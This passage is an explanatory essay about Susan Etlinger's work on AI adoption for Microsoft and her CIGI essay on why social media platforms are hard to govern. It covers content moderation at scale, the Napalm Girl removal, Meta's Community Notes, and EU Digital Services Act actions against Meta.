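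My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Leading the Shift* summarises another episode from the same day, about a research tool that the financial company Moody's launched in December 2023. Customers adopted it faster than any earlier Moody's product. Cristina Pieretti, who runs the business behind it, told Etlinger that neither Moody's nor its customers had known what to expect, so they experimented together before settling on a design. In Microsoft's *AI is a board-level discussion*, Etlinger interviewed Maribel Lopez, the founder of a research firm, about the data and technology a company needs before it can get much from AI.

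In the Microsoft podcast episode *Human agency is the force-multiplier for AI*, Etlinger and Scott Hanselman, who runs Microsoft's developer community, discussed the dangers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They talked about what happens when automated software breaks and why people need to understand its underlying layers to repair it. They also argued that human judgement should guide AI. A programmer who has let an agent write everything may be unable to repair the software or guide the agent. The episode followed Build 2025, Microsoft's developer conference that May, so Etlinger was still hosting the podcast some months after the Famoti episode. In spring 2026, Microsoft replaced the podcast with *The Shift*, a series about agents, and did not mention Etlinger in the announcement.

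### An analyst's advice and a vendor's

In Microsoft's *5 insights from the front lines of the platform shift* (2025), Etlinger drew her own lessons from the first eight episodes. She argued that because generative AI is probabilistic and nobody can be sure of its outcomes in advance, the best way to build expertise is "simply to start using it". She had also told the actuaries in 2019 that AI deals in probabilities, but then she went on to discuss the risks of bias and unexplainable decisions.

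The post includes some cautions: experiments need a clear problem to solve, and companies should involve their lawyers and governance staff from the start, test their models, and guard against bias and harmful content. But risk appears only as something to manage on the way to adoption. The post has no equivalent of the Salesforce guide's question about which uses a company will not allow, and nobody in it describes abandoning a project because AI was the wrong tool.

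This is hard to avoid because of how the guests were chosen. Microsoft invited people who had results to show, and a company whose AI project failed is unlikely to volunteer for an Azure podcast. Even if nine out of ten companies that "jump in and experiment" wasted their money, the podcast might interview only the tenth. The 2020 survey had many faults, but it did include the 8 per cent of companies that used no AI.

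Her change of employer probably isn't the whole explanation. A blog post promoting a podcast differs from an executive briefing, and by 2025 far more companies had decided to use AI and wanted to know how. Vendors had also been involved in her earlier work, since Salesforce paid for the guide. But the guide came from an outside firm with a reputation for independence to protect, whereas Microsoft both published her later work and sold AI.

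There is still a good case for taking such a job. Only insiders can do most of what Etlinger recommended in 2019, such as checking a feature before the team builds it or objecting to a harmful sale. An analyst usually hears about a product in a briefing, after the company has made the important decisions. Microsoft also supplies many other companies, so one better default setting in Azure might prevent more harm than a report that executives download and forget. That influence can be fragile, as Gebru's departure from Google shows, because an employee can press an objection only as far as her employer will tolerate. Neither of Etlinger's 2025 posts mentions a product that Microsoft changed or held back on ethical grounds, but companies seldom publicize such decisions.

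## Why social media platforms are hard to govern: the CIGI essay

Etlinger's main work for CIGI is about social media companies and the decisions they make for billions of users. Her interest in those decisions goes back to a talk that danah boyd, a founder of the research institute Data & Society, gave at the South by Southwest festival. Boyd described a mother and daughter who had changed their names and moved away after domestic violence. At 13 the girl wanted a Facebook account, and her mother agreed as long as only friends could see it. Facebook then made all profiles public without announcing it, and for two or three weeks anybody could have found her. Nothing happened to the girl, but the story made Etlinger ask who decides such things, as she recalled in The ConversAItion's *Leveraging Big Data for Good*.

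Etlinger's essay "What's So Difficult about Social Media Platform Governance?" appeared in CIGI's *Models for Platform Governance* (2019), a collection on the rules and institutions that govern social media companies. She asked why such rich and capable companies could not do more to stop disinformation and hate speech. People had used Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to spread false information around the Brexit vote and the 2016 US election, and to livestream the attacks on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The companies had written long rulebooks and hired thousands of moderators through contractors, but the incidents continued. Etlinger blamed the platforms' scale, technology and economics.

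### Scale, technology and economics

In 2019 Facebook had 2.41 billion monthly users, and each day people watched more than a billion hours of YouTube and sent 500 million tweets. No staff could review all of that, so the companies use software for much of their content moderation (finding posts that break the rules and removing, limiting or labelling them).

The software makes two kinds of mistake. In a false positive, it flags a harmless post. This can silence a human rights group that shares a violent video to expose an abuse, and it leads to protests about censorship. In a false negative, it misses a post that breaks the rules. Users then see the violence or abuse, and the company may be legally liable if it misses a removal deadline.

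Even very accurate software would make both mistakes in large numbers. Suppose that one in every 1,000 of those 500 million tweets breaks the rules, and that the software judges 99 per cent of both good and bad tweets correctly. It catches 495,000 bad tweets and misses 5,000, but it also flags about 5 million harmless ones. The company could set the software to flag fewer tweets, but the software would then miss more of the bad ones. If people each checked 1,000 flagged tweets a day, the company would need about 5,500 of them working every day to check them all. The work can also harm them. Etlinger cited reports of moderators who developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress or came to believe the fringe views in the videos they reviewed.

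Languages with few speakers are harder still to moderate, because software needs large numbers of correctly labelled examples to learn from. Carole Piovesan, a co-founder of the law firm INQ Data Law, told Etlinger that judging in real time whether a remark is likely to cause harm takes a team of local interpreters who know the dialect. The team must then agree on what the post means while it is spreading. Etlinger doubted that companies could obey laws that gave them only an hour to remove a post. A platform could stay out of places where it lacks interpreters, but Piovesan warned that this would widen the divide between people with and without access to social media. As a compromise, a platform could open in a new language but not recommend strangers' posts until the interpreters are in place.

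Interpreters can explain what a post means, but people may still disagree about whether it is acceptable. Some people see a photograph of a mother breastfeeding as a family picture, while others see it as pornography. Chris Riley, then director of public policy at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Etlinger that a single set of norms would have to meet the lowest common denominator of every country. He thought that trying to create one would be wrong because it would promote cultural hegemony.

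Etlinger argued that the companies' business models and share prices depend on growth in attention, meaning more users, longer visits and more sharing. She added that this did not excuse inaction. A site full of threats can drive away users and advertisers, but companies still have an incentive to enter a country before they can moderate what people write there.

Etlinger said that these problems are worse in combination, though she mostly discussed them one at a time. A small new market shows why she was right. As a platform grows there, it gains users whose language its software can barely process, and the audience may be too small for advertising to cover the cost of interpreters.

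### The "Napalm Girl" photograph

Her main example was Nick Ut's Pulitzer Prize-winning photograph from the Vietnam War, which Facebook removed in 2016. It shows Kim Phúc, a nine-year-old girl, naked and screaming as she flees a napalm attack. *Aftenposten*, Norway's largest newspaper, published an open letter accusing Facebook of censorship and abuse of power. Facebook recognised that the photograph was iconic but said it was difficult to allow a picture of a naked child in one case and not in others. It eventually restored the picture.

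Etlinger thought that a company's decision to remove or restore a picture also affects how later ones are judged, because moderation software learns from past decisions. If Facebook labels the photograph acceptable, it is unclear what the software should learn. It might learn to accept naked children in black-and-white pictures, and then let through images of abuse. Facebook could exempt copies of this one photograph, but the exemption would not cover photographs from later wars.

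A single example among millions hardly changes a model, so the precedent probably has more effect by changing the written rules. If Facebook told its moderators to allow nudity in news photographs, they would produce thousands of new labels that followed the rule, and the software would learn from those. Facebook's defence was also about its rule, under which even a moderator who knew all about the Vietnam War could have removed the picture.

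Etlinger wrote in 2019 that AI programs were not adept at context and nuance, which is now out of date. A current language model can recognise the photograph, explain its history, and detect the sarcasm in the tweet about a broken phone that she used as an example. It may still miss that a nickname became a threat in one town last week, and it can't settle whether a nudity rule should have an exception for news. Language models also bring their own problems, including bias. In the podcast interview, Etlinger discussed how hard it is to find and remove all of it, which matters when a model judges a dialect that was rare in its training data.

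### Sharing data on threats

One of Etlinger's three closing suggestions for further discussion was a secure way for platforms to share data on threats. A disinformation campaign typically runs on several platforms at once, so a sudden burst of similarly named accounts on Twitter may be a sign of trouble on Facebook too. But the companies are competitors with no trusted channel for such warnings, and Riley told her it was hard to know what they could share without breaking privacy or antitrust law.

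Platforms would also share their mistakes. A hundred protesters who open similarly named accounts on the same day can look like a troll army. If one platform flags them wrongly and the others act on its warning, the protesters lose their accounts everywhere. Etlinger discussed the legal obstacles but not this danger. Platforms could reduce the risk by treating a warning only as a reason to investigate.

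European regulators have since proposed something similar for fraud. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. The Digital Services Act is the EU's law on online platforms. Among other remedies, the Commission suggested that Meta exchange signals about suspicious content with trusted third parties, including banks. This is narrower than Etlinger's idea, since banks are not Meta's rivals, and it is not yet an obligation. But fraud is a good place to start, because people agree about it more than they do about political speech.

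### Letting outsiders judge content

Etlinger also raised the idea of chartering outside institutions to validate content, perhaps a non-partisan industry association or a government body. The platforms could then concentrate on how accounts behave, which is usually less subjective to judge than content. For example, a thousand accounts posting the same sentence in the same second are suspicious regardless of the sentence's content.

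Whoever validates content has great power over public debate. A government body might declare criticism of the government false, and an industry association would depend on the companies it judged. Etlinger's only safeguard was that the body be "non-partisan", and she did not explain how to keep it independent. It would also face the same large volume of posts in the same languages.

Meta used to do a modest version of this in the United States by labelling posts that independent fact-checkers had found false. In 2025 it replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections and Meta publishes only those that people from both political sides accept. Meta has more than 1.4 million contributors but only a little over 50,000 published notes, or about one for every 28 contributors (figures quoted in Mündges, 2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing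 What Success Looks Like*).

Meta says that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under its old fact-checking programme. But Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3.0 per cent of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. The figure for X, formerly Twitter, was 20.5 per cent. Both findings can be true if the volunteers are correcting different posts from the ones AFP checked. They may well be, because a note needs agreement from both sides, which is hardest to get on the most divisive claims. Meta told Mantzarlis that its system was newer than X's and needed time.

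In September 2026 Meta announced tests of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, where it may also drop professional fact-checking, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). In *Statement on Meta’s Community Notes testing in 16 Latin American countries* (2026), the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, urged the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking. They pointed out that the volunteers who write notes often rely on fact-checkers' work, and that notes could contribute to real harm in countries with political violence or large disinformation networks. In the United States, the board is the closest thing Meta still has to the outside institution Etlinger described, but it can only advise on a question like this.

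### Judging a company by its record

Finally, Etlinger suggested that reviewers stop judging removals in isolation. They would ask why a platform removed a post, whether a person was involved in the decision, which policy applied, how long it took and how the user could appeal. They would also examine the company's rules, spending and openness over time. This is sensible because even a careful platform will make some outrageous decisions when it makes millions of them.

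But a good overall record does not help a user whose post the platform wrongly removed. In the same collection, Pierre François Docquir wrote that users had virtually no remedy in such cases and presented a proposal for independent councils to oversee moderation. Etlinger partly addresses this by including appeals in the review, but she does not say who should hear them, and a company that hears appeals against its own decisions has little reason to admit mistakes.

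EU law has come closest to this suggestion. In the scam case, the European Commission examined Meta's first four annual risk assessments and found evidence that the company had failed to learn from experience. It also looked at results, citing millions of deceptive advertisements that users had seen billions of times. This is better than examining process alone, because a company can have excellent procedures and still let scams through. The findings are preliminary, and Meta can contest them. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

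Three days earlier, the European Commission had made Meta's promises on reporting and appeals legally binding, as it announced in *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Users will be able to reach the reporting tools in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, explain an appeal in a text box and attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, called the improvements superficial and noted that they do not solve the problem of unjustified account suspensions. A better form makes it easier to complain, but regulators also need to know how often Meta corrects its mistakes and how long it takes.

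Etlinger named the platforms' dependence on attention as a cause, but none of her suggestions would change it. The EU has begun to address that dependence. In July 2026 it preliminarily found that the design of Facebook and Instagram encourages addictive use (Law360, *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*). The features at issue include infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026).

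### Robert Fay's global board

Etlinger did not say who would carry out most of her suggestions. Robert Fay, CIGI's director of global economy, began the next essay in the collection with that question. He proposed a Digital Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created during the financial crisis to promote reform of financial regulation. Officials from member countries would oversee working groups of regulators, standards bodies, civil society and the platforms. The groups would coordinate standards on data, AI, social media content, competition and elections, and watch for new risks. Each country could adapt the standards to its own values.

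The two proposals could work together, since Fay's board might run the exchange of threat data that Etlinger wanted. But her essay shows why his board would have a harder job than the financial body it is modelled on. Governments broadly agree that they don't want banks to collapse, but they disagree about whether a video shows a protest or a riot, and some would like it removed. Letting each country adapt the standards avoids that argument but leaves much of the disagreement over content unresolved.

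Taylor Owen, who edited the collection, classed content moderation as a national policy matter with high regulatory risk, and bot identification as a matter for international coordination with moderate risk. His classification fits Etlinger's distinction between content and account behaviour, and suggests that governments should start with fake accounts. Drezner (2022), in *Why Global Platform Governance is a Sham*, was blunter about the prospects for worldwide rules. The rules that now bind Meta in Europe came from the European Union, a regional body that can impose fines.

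By early 2021 Etlinger sounded more hopeful about the law than she had in her 2019 slides. She told The ConversAItion that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, was a bit of a nightmare to put into practice, but she admired it for treating digital rights as an extension of human rights. She also hoped the United States would pass more laws to protect consumers, especially vulnerable groups. On the day of the interview, CIGI published another piece by her, written with two other fellows, about the women who inspired them in technology governance.
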